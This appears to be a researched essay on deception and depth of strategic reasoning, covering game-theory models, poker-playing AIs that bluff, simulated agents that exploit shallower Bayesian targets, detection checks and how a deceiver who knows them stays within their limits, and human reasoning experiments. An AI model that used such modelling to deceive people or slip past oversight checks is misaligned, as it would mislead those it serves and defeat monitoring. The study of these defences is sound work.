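A sender who doesn't know q can lie at random half the time. The receiver then finds the coin half the time whatever she does, so the sender can't lose on average, but he gives up what he could have won from a receiver who believed him.

### D-Day

The sender's estimate of q has to reflect who else is playing, including receivers who are making estimates about him. Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2001; published in full in 2003) analyses such a mixed population using the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies could land at Calais or Normandy. They set up a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais, then landed in Normandy while the Germans overdefended Calais.

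In the model, a landing at an undefended Calais is worth *a* to the Allies, where *a* is greater than 1 because Calais was easier to attack. A landing at an undefended Normandy is worth 1, and a landing on a defended beach is worth 0. The Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. The real episode is puzzling because the Germans had little reason to trust a signal that was so easy to fake, and because the Allies, if they expected the feint to work, could have feinted at Normandy and landed at Calais, the more valuable target.

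Equilibrium among fully rational players doesn't explain why the Allies tried to deceive the Germans about the D-Day landings, or why the Germans believed them. Any message that helped the Germans would hurt the Allies, so in equilibrium the Allies send messages that carry no information, and the Germans ignore them. If a successful attack is worth 1.4 to the Allies at Calais and 1 at Normandy, and a failed attack is worth 0, the Allies attack Calais 42% of the time and Normandy 58%, for an average gain of 0.58.

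Crawford adds players with fixed levels, whom he calls Mortals. Allied Mortals are Truthtellers or Liars, and both attack Calais. German Mortals are Believers, who take messages literally, or Inverters, who assume the opposite. (His senders alternate between truth and lies from one level to the next, because each receiver responds to a sender at the same level.) He also adds Sophisticated players, who know the share of each type and best-respond to all of them, including one another. Suppose the shares are as follows.

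| Player | Share of own side | Behaviour | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied Truthteller | 20% | Signals Calais, attacks Calais | 0.21 |
| Allied Liar | 60% | Signals Normandy, attacks Calais | 0.63 |
| Allied Sophisticated | 20% | Signals Calais, attacks Normandy | 0.85 |
| German Believer | 45% | Defends the beach signalled | −1.04 |
| German Inverter | 15% | Defends the other beach | −0.28 |
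| German Sophisticated | 40% | Always defends Calais | −0.20 |

When a Sophisticated German sees a signal for Calais, it is equally likely to have come from a Truthteller who means it or a Sophisticated opponent who doesn't. He risks losing 1.4 if he guards Normandy but only 1 if he guards Calais, so he guards Calais, knowing he will be wrong half the time. The Allied trick works on him because some Allies are naive and signal truthfully.

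The other puzzle, why the Allies landed in Normandy rather than at Calais, has a similar answer. Sophisticated Germans never leave Calais, so a Sophisticated Ally who feinted at Normandy and attacked Calais would catch only the Believers out of position and gain 0.63. By landing in Normandy, he catches both groups and gains 0.85. With three Believers to every Inverter, landing at Calais is better only if Believers make up more than 58% of the Germans.

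This advantage disappears when Sophisticated players are common on both sides. They then have to randomize their signals and their choice of beach, which cancels out one another's gains from fooling Mortals. Every type, including Mortals, gets the same average result as in the ordinary equilibrium, a gain of 0.58 for the Allies and a loss of 0.58 for the Germans. Crawford suggests that the number of Sophisticated players would tend to grow until the population reached about this point.

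Sophisticated players don't need deeply nested beliefs for any of this. When they act predictably, at most three rounds of ruling out inferior plans are enough to identify their strategy. They do well because they know the mix of player types they face, which they could have learned from other conflicts.

### Targets who think in averages

*Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) explains deception without assigning the target a level of recursive belief modelling. It starts from the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven young kids. The kids know that the wolf has a rough voice and black feet, and they turn him away first because of his voice and then because of his feet. He softens his voice and whitens his feet, and they let him in. Their cues are generally reliable, but the kids forget that they have just revealed them to the wolf. The wolf only has to fix whatever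 they last complained about.

The kids underrate how much behaviour depends on the situation, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In Ettinger and Jehiel's theory of this error, a target knows how each type of person behaves on average across a group of situations, but not how that behaviour varies within the group. She can still reach badly wrong conclusions, even though her averages are accurate and she updates on them correctly.

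In their example, two people play a zero-sum game twice. If the first player chooses "Up", he earns 5 when the second plays "Left" and 3 when she plays "Right". If he chooses "Down", he earns 0 against Left and 7 against Right. He also has a third option, which nobody uses. Half of the first players are coarse thinkers, who always play Up. The other half are rational, and play Up in the first round and Down in the second. The second player knows that rational opponents play Up half the time overall, so when she sees Up in the first round, she raises the probability that her opponent is coarse from 1/2 to 2/3. She then expects another Up with probability 5/6 and plays Right. A rational opponent plays Down and earns 7, for a total of 12 over the two rounds.

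Averaged over both types of opponent, she loses 10. She could have limited her loss to about 7.8 by randomizing, but her mistaken inference leads her to think she can do better. She fails because she doesn't notice that the second round differs from the first, not because she reasons at too high or too low a level. Teaching her to nest more beliefs would not obviously fix this.

In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2016), Ettinger and Jehiel tested the idea on people over twenty rounds. In each round, a sender reported which of two states had occurred, and the receiver guessed the state and then learned whether the report was true. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more when receivers guessed wrong. In the main version, these people had to lie in about half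 the rounds, and receivers knew that proportion.

A coarse receiver assumes that a human sender is equally likely to lie in any round, so each true report makes her more confident that the sender is a machine. Her estimate of that probability starts at 20% and rises to 33%, 50%, 67% and, after four true reports, 80%. She is then 90% sure that the report in the crucial round will be true. Roughly 27% of senders told the truth four times and then lied, and they earned more than other senders, whereas in equilibrium every strategy in use should earn the same.

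The results fit a population in which three-quarters of people reason coarsely. The one large exception is that when the game ended straight after the fifth round, only 5% of senders built up trust and then lied.

These receivers were suspicious because they knew that human senders lied half the time. A sender could still beat them with the second-order belief "she will think I always tell the truth", or with a rule of saving lies for when they matter. The ranking by order is therefore only a rough guide. A suspicious target requires third-order reasoning only if her suspicion changes with her situation.

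### Poker programs that bluff

Computers bluff very well at poker, and some of the best have no model of the person they are playing. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus, which beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. Libratus computes an overall strategy from a simplified version of the game, then works out the later stages of a hand in finer detail as it plays. Its makers said in The Winnower's *Science AMA Series* that the program ignores statistics about its opponents and never looked at their cards, even when the players had shown them. Pluribus learned entirely from games against itself, according to Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker*. Carnegie Mellon University reports that it came out ahead over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time.

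Brown told Popular Science, in *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, that a player who bets only on good hands teaches opponents to fold. How often to bluff can be calculated. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100 on the last round. His opponent can pay $100 for a chance at $200, so if one bet in three is a bluff, calling and folding are equally good for her and she can't exploit him. If he bluffs less often, she can safely fold, and if he bluffs more often, she should always call.

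Such a bluff is deceptive by Sobel's definition. The opponent's beliefs are right on average, but here she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a weak hand is strong, and she would have been closer to the truth had the player not bet. Sobel observes that randomized equilibria of zero-sum games are typically deceptive in this way when one player has private information and the other sees his actions.

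It is harder to say whether this is strategic deception. The right rate of bluffing depends on how a rational opponent would interpret a bet, so a calculation about an opponent's inferences does shape the strategy. But that opponent is generic, and the program does not choose a particular bluff because it expects the actual opponent to believe it. In the example, an opponent who plays her own equilibrium strategy calls half the time, so the bluff is equally likely to win or lose $100 and is no better on average than giving up the hand. The player bluffs because the whole pattern of bets is safe. Professionals did lose money by folding better hands, but on the definition used here the bluffing falls short of strategic deception.

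Equilibrium computation can therefore substitute for depth, but only if the program is given the rules, the possible moves and the payoffs in advance. In a used-car sale, these aren't all specified. Equilibrium play is also mainly defensive. In the coin game, an equilibrium sender lies half the time and only breaks even against a receiver who believes everything he says, while a level-1 sender wins a dollar from her every round.

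## Why a shallower agent can be deceived by a deeper one, and where the argument stops

A level-1 sender can win a dollar every round from a receiver who believes everything he says, but only because she never learns from her losses. Alon and colleagues argue that learning would not necessarily protect her. On their account, a deeper agent can go on deceiving a target who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. The argument has four steps:

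1. An agent with finite depth considers only opponents shallower than itself. A DoM(0) agent, for example, assumes that everyone it meets is DoM(−1) and models nobody.
2. Evidence cannot make the agent believe in a kind of opponent it has ruled out. In Bayesian updating, the new odds on a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by how much better it fits the evidence than its rival does, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero.
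3. A deeper agent has a model of the shallower agent's beliefs, so it can work out in advance how each of its own actions would change them.
4. It can therefore choose actions that make a false hypothesis look likely, and then profit from the mistake.

If all four steps hold, the relative-advantage claim follows from the structure of belief modelling, whatever the game.

### Posing as a random sender

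Alon and colleagues simulated this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, the sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

The receiver is a DoM(0) agent who considers three kinds of DoM(−1) sender. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often. The other two each have a threshold, the minimum share they want to keep, of 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. A threshold sender starts with an offer close to zero and raises it each time the receiver refuses. Once the receiver accepts or the sender reaches the threshold, the sender repeats the same offer until the game ends.

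The receiver should refuse low offers from a threshold sender, because refusing brings better ones. She should take whatever a random sender offers, because refusing him achieves nothing. She can usually tell the two kinds of sender apart within a few rounds.

The DoM(1) sender also has a threshold, but he can predict how the receiver will interpret each offer. He opens with a fairly generous offer and then cuts it sharply. A threshold sender would hardly ever open so high, and would not cut an offer she had already accepted, so she concludes that his offers are random and accepts low ones for the rest of the game.

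Suppose she initially thinks the three kinds of sender are equally likely, and that a threshold sender would open with 0.5 only 1% of the time. A random sender does so one time in 11, or 9.1% of the time. That single offer raises her probability that he is random from 33% to 82%. The low offers that follow do not expose him, because a random sender is as likely to offer 0.5 once and then 0.1 eleven times as to produce any other particular sequence of 12 offers. The sequence looks suspicious to us because we can imagine someone producing it on purpose, but the receiver has no such hypothesis. Bayesian updating only ranks the hypotheses she has, without testing whether the best of them fits the evidence well.

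On average, the sender keeps about 40% more than the receiver expects if his threshold is 0.1, and about 70% more if it is 0.5. These figures compare what he keeps with what she expects, not with what he would have earned by playing honestly.

He also knows a great deal about her, including how much random error there is in her choices. A deceiver who is wrong about his target can lose by trying to deceive her, as a second simulation shows. Two players repeatedly choose a row and a column in one of two games. The row player may know which game it is, but the column player does not, and neither sees any payoffs until all 12 rounds are over. The column player loses whatever the row player wins:

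| Payoff to the row player | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A DoM(−1) row player who knows which game is being played assumes that his opponent picks columns at random. In game 1 the top row would then give him 2 points on average and the bottom row 2/3, so he plays top. In game 2 he plays bottom. A DoM(0) column player who sees him play top can infer that it is game 1, choose the middle column, and lose nothing. A DoM(1) row player exploits this inference by starting with the bottom row in game 1. The column player concludes that it is game 2, chooses the left column, and loses 4 points a round.

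A DoM(2) column player expects this trick. When she sees the bottom row, she infers it is game 1 and chooses the right column, winning 2 points a round from the DoM(1) player. He assumes she is DoM(0) and attributes her strange choices to random error.

### Three conditions for deception

Alon and colleagues call a policy (a plan for what to do in every situation) deceptive if it meets three conditions. Here, π† is the deceiver's policy and θ† is his true type, meaning his goals and beliefs.

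**Motive.** The deceiver expects π† to earn him at least as much as any other policy π:

V(π†) ≥ V(π).

**False belief.** During some set of rounds, the victim considers at least one false type θ* no less likely than the true one, given the history h_t that she has observed:

P(θ* | h_t) ≥ P(θ† | h_t).

**Harm.** The victim's actual reward r_t falls short of the reward she expected:

r_t − E(r̂_t) < 0.

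The false-belief condition is weak if a sender's type includes his depth. A DoM(0) receiver then gives every DoM(1) sender a probability of zero, so even a completely open DoM(1) sender would satisfy the condition. In the simulation, Alon and colleagues instead apply it to whether the sender has a threshold, which the receiver could have got right. Throughout the game, she thinks he is more likely to be random than to have one.

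The ideal measure of harm would compare the victim's choice with that of a deeper agent in her position who could see through the trick. The victim can't simulate such an agent, so Alon and colleagues instead use her own expectations as the benchmark. Bad luck can also leave her with less than she expected, so a shortfall counts as evidence of deception only when the other conditions also hold.

### Does logic impose the limit?

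The argument depends heavily on its first step, that a finite agent considers only shallower opponents. Alon and colleagues argue that this follows from logic, because an agent that modelled a more sophisticated one would have to model itself from outside the hierarchy, which would lead to paradoxes of self-reference. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, whose I-POMDP framework the simulations use, instead limited the nesting so that a computer could at least approximate the solutions.

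Self-reference causes trouble for models of belief. The economist Adam Brandenburger and the logician H. Jerome Keisler found a two-person paradox, which *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) restates as "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." Here an assumption is a person's strongest belief, which implies everything else they believe about the matter. The question of whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong has no consistent answer. If she does, the assumption she attributes to him is correct, so she should not believe that it is wrong. If she does not, the assumption is incorrect, so she should believe that it is wrong.

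As Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) explain in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, it follows that every model of Ann's and Bob's beliefs leaves out some beliefs that we can describe. Call a model complete if, for every statement about one of them that its language can express, the model has a state in which the other assumes exactly that statement. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no model is complete for all the statements in its own first-order language (the language of "and", "not", "all" and "some").

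However, the theorem does not rank agents by depth. It leaves gaps in what Ann can assume about Bob and in what Bob can assume about Ann, and it allows each to model the other as an equal. In Harsanyi's types, the seller's and the buyer's beliefs already refer to each other without either being a level above. Brandenburger and Keisler also constructed models that are complete for statements built without negation. The paradox does not arise for these statements because it needs a negative word like "wrong".

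A result about computation also falls short of proving the limit. Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, showed that in many repeated games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a computer program can carry out certain strategies to which no program can carry out a best response. This restricts deep agents as well as shallow ones. A deceiver could know exactly how his target makes decisions and still have no way to compute the most profitable way of exploiting her. (The problem does not arise in a game of 12 rounds with a few possible moves, where a deceiver could in principle compare every plan.)

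The argument has another gap, because a receiver who leaves out deeper senders can still include their behaviour. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework, a model of another agent can be any computable rule that maps the agent's observations to probabilities for its next action. "Offer 0.5 once, then 0.1 every time" is such a rule, and it involves no beliefs about anyone. If the receiver had given this rule a probability of 1% and divided the rest equally among her three original hypotheses, she would be about 79% sure of it after seeing an offer of 0.5 followed by one of 0.1.

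Adding hypotheses one at a time would not make the receiver safe, because a deeper sender who knew she was considering this pattern could switch to a different one. She missed the deception because none of the three hypotheses Alon and colleagues gave her resembled the sender she met.

### Agents that can model their equals

It is hard for an agent to model another agent as capable as itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with two programs that each try to predict the other by running it. The first runs the second, which runs the first again, so neither ever finishes. More computing power does not solve the problem. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both could predict each other with certainty, one would always match and the other would always avoid matching,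 which is impossible.

Fallenstein and colleagues get around this with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask it whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than some number p. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

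A program designed to defy prediction could ask the oracle whether it is more than 50% likely to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the program's probability of outputting 1 were above 50%, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always output 0, a contradiction. A probability below 50% leads to the opposite contradiction. At exactly 50%, the oracle can answer yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with that probability.

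Two players who consult the same oracle can reason about each other without either being deeper. In matching pennies, each chooses heads half the time. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such players always play an equilibrium.

These players know each other's programs, whereas a target usually has to learn about her opponent from his actions. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found that in infinitely repeated games, players who choose their best response to their own beliefs will learn to predict one another and approach equilibrium, provided that each starts out giving some probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition, known as a grain of truth, fails if a player has ruled out the right hypothesis. *fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the condition as unachievable in the real world, because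 an agent is part of the environment it is trying to model.

This condition is hard to meet because it is circular. Ann's best strategy depends on which strategies she thinks Ben might use. For Ben to have a grain of truth, her best strategy must be one that he thinks she might use, and the same must hold for Ann's beliefs about his best strategy. Game theorists therefore looked for a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face. For two decades they found only small or uninteresting examples, and several proofs that the task was impossible under certain conditions.

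*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies in which a Bayesian agent keeps a grain of truth even when its environment contains other equally powerful Bayesian agents. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues completed the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Their set contains every strategy a computer can carry out, as well as the best responses of players with any reasonable starting beliefs about the set. They also show that players can approach equilibrium without knowing the rules of the game, or even that other players exist, if they explore more than a purely Bayesian agent would.

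The earlier impossibility proofs do not apply because they rely on assumptions that this set violates. One proof assumes that for every randomized strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the randomized strategy gives at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues construct a randomized strategy that has no such counterpart. It goes through a list of all programs, one per round, queries the oracle about what that program would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, so each one fails to match it in at least one round.

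So logic does not forbid an agent from modelling others as capable as itself, but this gives little practical help to someone facing a deceiver. No one can build a perfect reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can produce better and better approximations to one, but it can never determine how close it has come. All the players must also use the same oracle, and a deceiver has an obvious interest in not sharing one with its target. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture.

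A receiver may also learn the truth about a sender too late. Suppose she initially gives the true hypothesis a probability of one in a million, and each of his actions is twice as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternative. She needs 20 observations just to reach even odds, so a 12-round game would end too soon.

### Protection that does not depend on depth

A target who cannot model her opponent may still be able to stop him from exploiting her. In a zero-sum game she can choose the strategy with the best worst case, called a minimax strategy. If x stands for her possible strategies, including random ones, and y for his, it guarantees her an average payoff of at least

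v = max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)],

where u is her payoff. The formula already allows for the most damaging thing he could do, so it does not matter how he arrives at it or how many layers of belief he can handle.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) illustrates the idea with matching pennies, where a player who randomizes gives her opponent nothing to predict. Similarly, if the receiver in the earlier coin game ignores the sender and picks a box at random, she breaks even on average, whether he is level-1 or level-100.

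Such protection may leave a player worse off against an honest opponent. In the row-and-column game, a column player who always chooses the right column never loses more than 2 points in a round, compared with the 4 she loses to a successful deceiver. But she also loses 2 points every round against the truthful DoM(−1) row player, when she could have lost none by drawing the obvious inference from his moves.

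Ignoring people's messages works best when senders lose nothing by sending them. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* describes simulated buyers who feign interest in an item they don't want so that the seller will misjudge their preferences. Sellers who can anticipate this learn to disregard the buyers' behaviour. In that model, a seller needs theory of mind to become sceptical, but could follow a rule of ignoring buyers' signals without it.

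In the ultimatum game, a minimax strategy does not protect the receiver from exploitation. The sender's offers are money as well as messages, so she has to respond to them. Her guaranteed payoff is zero, because he can always offer nothing, and she earns more than that even while he is deceiving her. The inference from "she cannot model him" to "he can exploit her" therefore depends on the game, and it fails completely in matching pennies.

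### Noticing that something is wrong

For games like this, Alon and colleagues propose a defence that does not require the receiver to understand the deception. She goes wrong because she only compares her hypotheses with one another. They add two checks, each testing whether a hypothesis fits the facts well enough on its own.

**Typical behaviour.** The receiver simulates many senders of each kind she knows about and compresses their sequences of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. If the real sender's offers shrink by an unusual amount compared with the simulated ones, she rules out that kind of sender. In the row-and-column game, where a player's moves should follow a steadier pattern, a simpler test is enough. It compares how often the opponent has chosen each action with how often he should have, and requires that

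|observed frequency − expected frequency| ≤ δ × expected frequency,

where δ sets how much deviation the player tolerates.

The receiver also compares her total earnings with the total she would expect from each kind of sender. A random sender offers 0.5 on average, so over 12 rounds she should expect about 6 units, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If a sender offers 0.5 once and 0.1 eleven times, she gets 1.6 units, which is four standard deviations below that.

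She permanently rules out any kind of sender that fails either check. When none is left, she concludes that the sender is outside her model and stops relying on her beliefs about him. In a zero-sum game, she then plays a minimax strategy. In the ultimatum game, she refuses every further offer, a punishment known as a grim trigger. If she refuses an offer of 0.1, she loses 0.1 and he loses 0.9, so the threat can deter a sender who knows about it.

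Alon and colleagues assume that the sender knows about the defence and understands exactly how its checks work. In their simulations he still poses as random, but he has to vary his offers and pay out enough to keep her total plausible. With one combination of settings, the ratio of his total earnings to hers fell by more than 40%. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 takes part only when the checks are lax, because strict ones would force him to offer more than he is willing to give. In the row-and-column game, the defence protects the DoM(1) row player from the DoM(2) column player who sees through his bluff. The row player notices that her choices are not typical of a DoM(0) player and goes back to playing truthfully, after which neither gains anything from the other.

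With this defence, the sender can still deceive the receiver, but he makes less money from it. He uses his model of her to predict when she will raise the alarm, and he stays just inside the limits for as long as that pays.

### False alarms

Strict checks also flag senders that really are random. Punishing these senders achieves nothing, since they don't respond to what the receiver does. If she raises a false alarm after the fourth round, she gives up eight rounds worth an average of 0.5 each, or 4 of the 6 units she could have expected from the whole game.

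To measure this loss, Alon and colleagues tried every combination of five settings for each check. With the strictest settings, the receiver often broke off the game with a truly random sender, and her average reward fell sharply. The definition of the reward check partly explains this. At a setting of 0.3, her total passes only if it lies between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. A random sender will fail this test more than half the time in any round, and a single failure rules him out permanently. A deceiver can plan his offers to stay within the permitted range, which a random sender cannot do. The test also excludes totals that are too high, so a sender can fail it by being unusually generous.

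Looser settings would produce fewer false alarms but would let more deception go undetected. Alon and colleagues found that the best settings against a deceiver with a low threshold were not the best against one with a high threshold, or against a random sender. The receiver has to decide how suspicious to be before she knows which kind of sender she faces.

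## How deep people reason about one another

Designers set the reasoning depth of simulated players, but researchers have to infer the depth of real people from their behaviour. Most have used games in which each extra step of reasoning leads to a different choice. People usually take between one and three steps in these games, but it is much harder to tell whether they could take more.

### Guessing games

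Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play the guessing game for four rounds, with a prize of about $13 per round. The winning number was half the average in some groups, two-thirds of it in others, and four-thirds in the rest. Changing the multiplier helped test whether people start from 50. If they do, and then take one or two steps, their guesses should gather around 25 and 12.5 when the multiplier is a half, and around 33 and 22 when it is two-thirds. In the first round, almost half the guesses in those groups fell near one of the two steps. Whatever the multiplier, no more than 10% of guesses were three or more steps from 50, and nobody in the half or two-thirds groups chose the equilibrium guess of 0.

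Guesses in these groups fell from one round to the next, and by the fourth round more than half of those in the one-half groups were below 1. They fell because players started from a lower number each round, not because they had learned to reason more deeply. Everyone saw the average after each round, and when Nagel measured the next guesses from that average instead of from 50, the most common number of steps was still two.

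Taking two steps of reasoning was often best. In the one-half groups, the best first-round guess was about 13.5, and nearly 30% of players guessed close to that.

A single guess can also have more than one explanation. With a multiplier of two-thirds, a guess of 22.2 could come from a level-2 player, or from a player who rules out every guess above 66.7 and assumes the others choose at random from the rest. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, told such rules apart by having each person play 16 different games without learning the results. Each player has her own permitted range and target, and earns more the closer her guess is to her target times her partner's guess. For example, one player might be able to guess from 300 to 900 with a target of 0.7, while her partner can guess from 100 to 900 with a target of 1.3.

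| Her way of reasoning | Guess she expects from her partner | Her own guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 500 (the average of a random choice) | 350 |
| Level-2 | 780 | 546 |
| Level-3 | 455 | 318.5 |
| Rule out her partner's bad guesses, then assume a random choice | 645 | 451.5 |
| Equilibrium | 390 | 300 |

A person's guesses across sixteen games can identify the rule they followed. Of the 88 people in the main experiment, 43 matched one rule exactly in at least seven games: 20 were level-1, 12 were level-2, three were level-3 and eight played the equilibrium. Nobody's guesses clearly matched a rule based on eliminating bad choices. The other 45 fitted the candidate rules less well. After checking whether other patterns of guessing explained the choices better, Costa-Gomes and Crawford left 30 of the 88 unclassified.

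### The 11–20 game

People might stop early in guessing games because the arithmetic is awkward or the starting point is vague. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) presents a game with neither problem. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The obvious request is 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on.

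Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. They also tried two variations. In one, a player who asks for 20 can also win the bonus if the other player asks for 11. In the other, asking for 20 pays 20 shekels and every other choice pays 17 plus any bonus, so going from one step to five costs nothing.

| Request | Level | Basic game (108 students) | Bonus possible at 20 (72 students) | Equal cost for every step (53 students) |
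|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 11 to 16 | 4 or more, or a guess | 20% | 7% | 16% |

The students also explained their choices in writing. Most of those who asked for 17, 18 or 19 described the steps of reasoning that led them there. Only one student in the basic game described a request of 16 as four steps, and many of those who asked for 16 or less said they were guessing.

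Students took fewer steps when the steps were free than they did in the basic game. Arad and Rubinstein suspect that the new wording drew attention to 20 and led students to expect others to choose it. They conclude that people stop at three steps because they don't believe others will take more than two. The payoffs fit this explanation. Given the choices students made in the basic game, a request of 17 earned an average of 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 shekels, more than any other number. A fourth step would have lowered the average to 22.4, and a fifth to 16.2.

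Lindner and Sutter found in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game* that repeating the game did not make people reason more deeply. Time pressure brought their choices closer to equilibrium, but perhaps by coincidence. In equilibrium, half of all requests are for 15 or 16, so a hurried player who picks a number without much thought can look as if she has taken four or five steps of reasoning.

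### Ring games

Estimates from guessing games and the 11–20 game depend on the anchor. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) avoided this by using ring games, in which each player's earnings depend on her own choice and one neighbour's. A later experiment in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023) shows how ring games work.

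Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan form a ring and play two games. Ann's best choice, whatever anyone else does, is option a in the first game and option d in the second. The others' payoffs are the same in both games. Bob's earnings depend on Ann's choice. His best reply to a is b, which earns him 16, and his best reply to d is a, which earns him 18. He therefore switches from b to a if he expects Ann to be rational, but has no reason to switch if he has not considered her payoffs.

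Carol's earnings depend on Bob, so she should switch only if she thinks that Bob thinks Ann is rational. Dan has to reason one layer further than Carol. Each participant plays all four roles, and the experimenter looks for the role in which they stop responding to the change in Ann's payoffs.

Kneeland found that 93% of people were rational, 71% were rational and believed that others were, 44% also had second-order beliefs that others were rational, and 22% had third-order beliefs or higher. These figures depend on the assumption that someone who does not reason as far as Ann will ignore a change in Ann's payoffs, but they do not depend on an anchor. The percentages are cumulative, so people were spread broadly, with about a fifth to a quarter stopping at each stage after the first.

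### Competitive games

In the 11–20 game, one player's bonus doesn't reduce the other's payoff. Goodie, Doshi and Young (2012) instead used fixed-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012), in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, report that people's choices in these games were consistent with three levels of reasoning, whereas most earlier research had found only one. They attribute the difference to competition, which makes the game simpler to think about.

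Qu and colleagues tested whether people model an opponent or just keep track of its past moves. Participants believed they were playing against a person, but their opponent followed one of three fixed patterns, ranging from a short-sighted player to one who predicted the participant's own predictions. A model that only counted past moves had errors roughly five to twelve times as large as those of I-POMDP models, in which the player holds beliefs about the opponent's level of reasoning.

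People revised those beliefs slowly. In one of the fitted models, an observation that should have multiplied the odds that an opponent was of a particular kind by ten multiplied them by only 1.1 to 1.7, depending on the group.

The highest estimates of how deeply people reason about one another come from the Mod game, which is like rock-paper-scissors but has more moves. In rock-paper-scissors, three steps of reasoning bring a player back to her starting move, so deep and shallow players can make the same choice. With more moves, more levels of reasoning lead to different choices. Veltman and colleagues found that people who knew they were facing second- and third-order software opponents used up to fourth-order theory of mind, and did better as a result. Fourth-order theory of mind corresponds to fifth-order on the scale that counts the player's own belief.

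This is a statistical fit to repeated play, and a player might produce the same fit by learning to stay a certain distance ahead of the software. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a fixed human limit of two or three steps. Unlike the students in Tel Aviv, these players had been told that their opponents were sophisticated and had time to learn how those opponents played.

### Sentences and stories

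Psychologists have tested depth more directly by asking people about nested beliefs. Arad and Rubinstein cite work by Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall (1998) as showing that almost everyone understands shorter sentences of this kind, but most people cannot follow a fourth-order one, such as "Ann thinks Ben thinks Ann thinks Ben thinks it is raining". But O'Grady and colleagues (2015) reported that people could follow as many as seven levels in stories and acted scenes.

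Wilson and colleagues (2023) found that such scores were inflated because people could answer correctly after following only part of the chain. For example, a story about a used car might end by asking whether the seller thinks the buyer thinks the mechanic thinks the gearbox is sound or failing. If everyone in the story is right about what the others think, a reader can answer correctly by remembering only the mechanic's opinion, which is one of the question's three layers.

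Games allow a similar shortcut. Arad and Rubinstein point out that a level-3 player doesn't need to hold a nested sentence in mind. She can work out that a level-0 player asks for 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19 and a level-2 player asks for 18, and she should ask for 17. At each stage she has to remember only the last number. Someone who does badly on nested sentences may therefore reach a high level in a game, so a high level is weak evidence that a person can follow equally deep nested beliefs in conversation.

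### Unable to go deeper, or seeing no reason to?

A player who stops after two steps of reasoning may be incapable of a third, or she may think that everyone else will take only one. Crawford notes that even people who could work out an equilibrium may doubt that others can.

*Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) reviews several experiments that varied what people knew about their opponents. Agranov and colleagues matched people with one another, with economics graduate students, or with players who chose at random. Alaoui and Penta told people that their opponents studied humanities or sciences, or had scored high or low on a test. In both cases, people played differently depending on what they had heard. Their ability had not changed, so at least some of them had been reasoning less deeply than they could.

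A training experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford gives similar evidence. They taught a separate group to predict a computer opponent that followed a known rule, and paid them according to how well they responded to it. A large majority could identify the guesses required by any of the main rules, including equilibrium. This shows that people can learn deeper rules, but not that they would have found them unaided. The experimenters had also sent away anyone who failed a test after the training.

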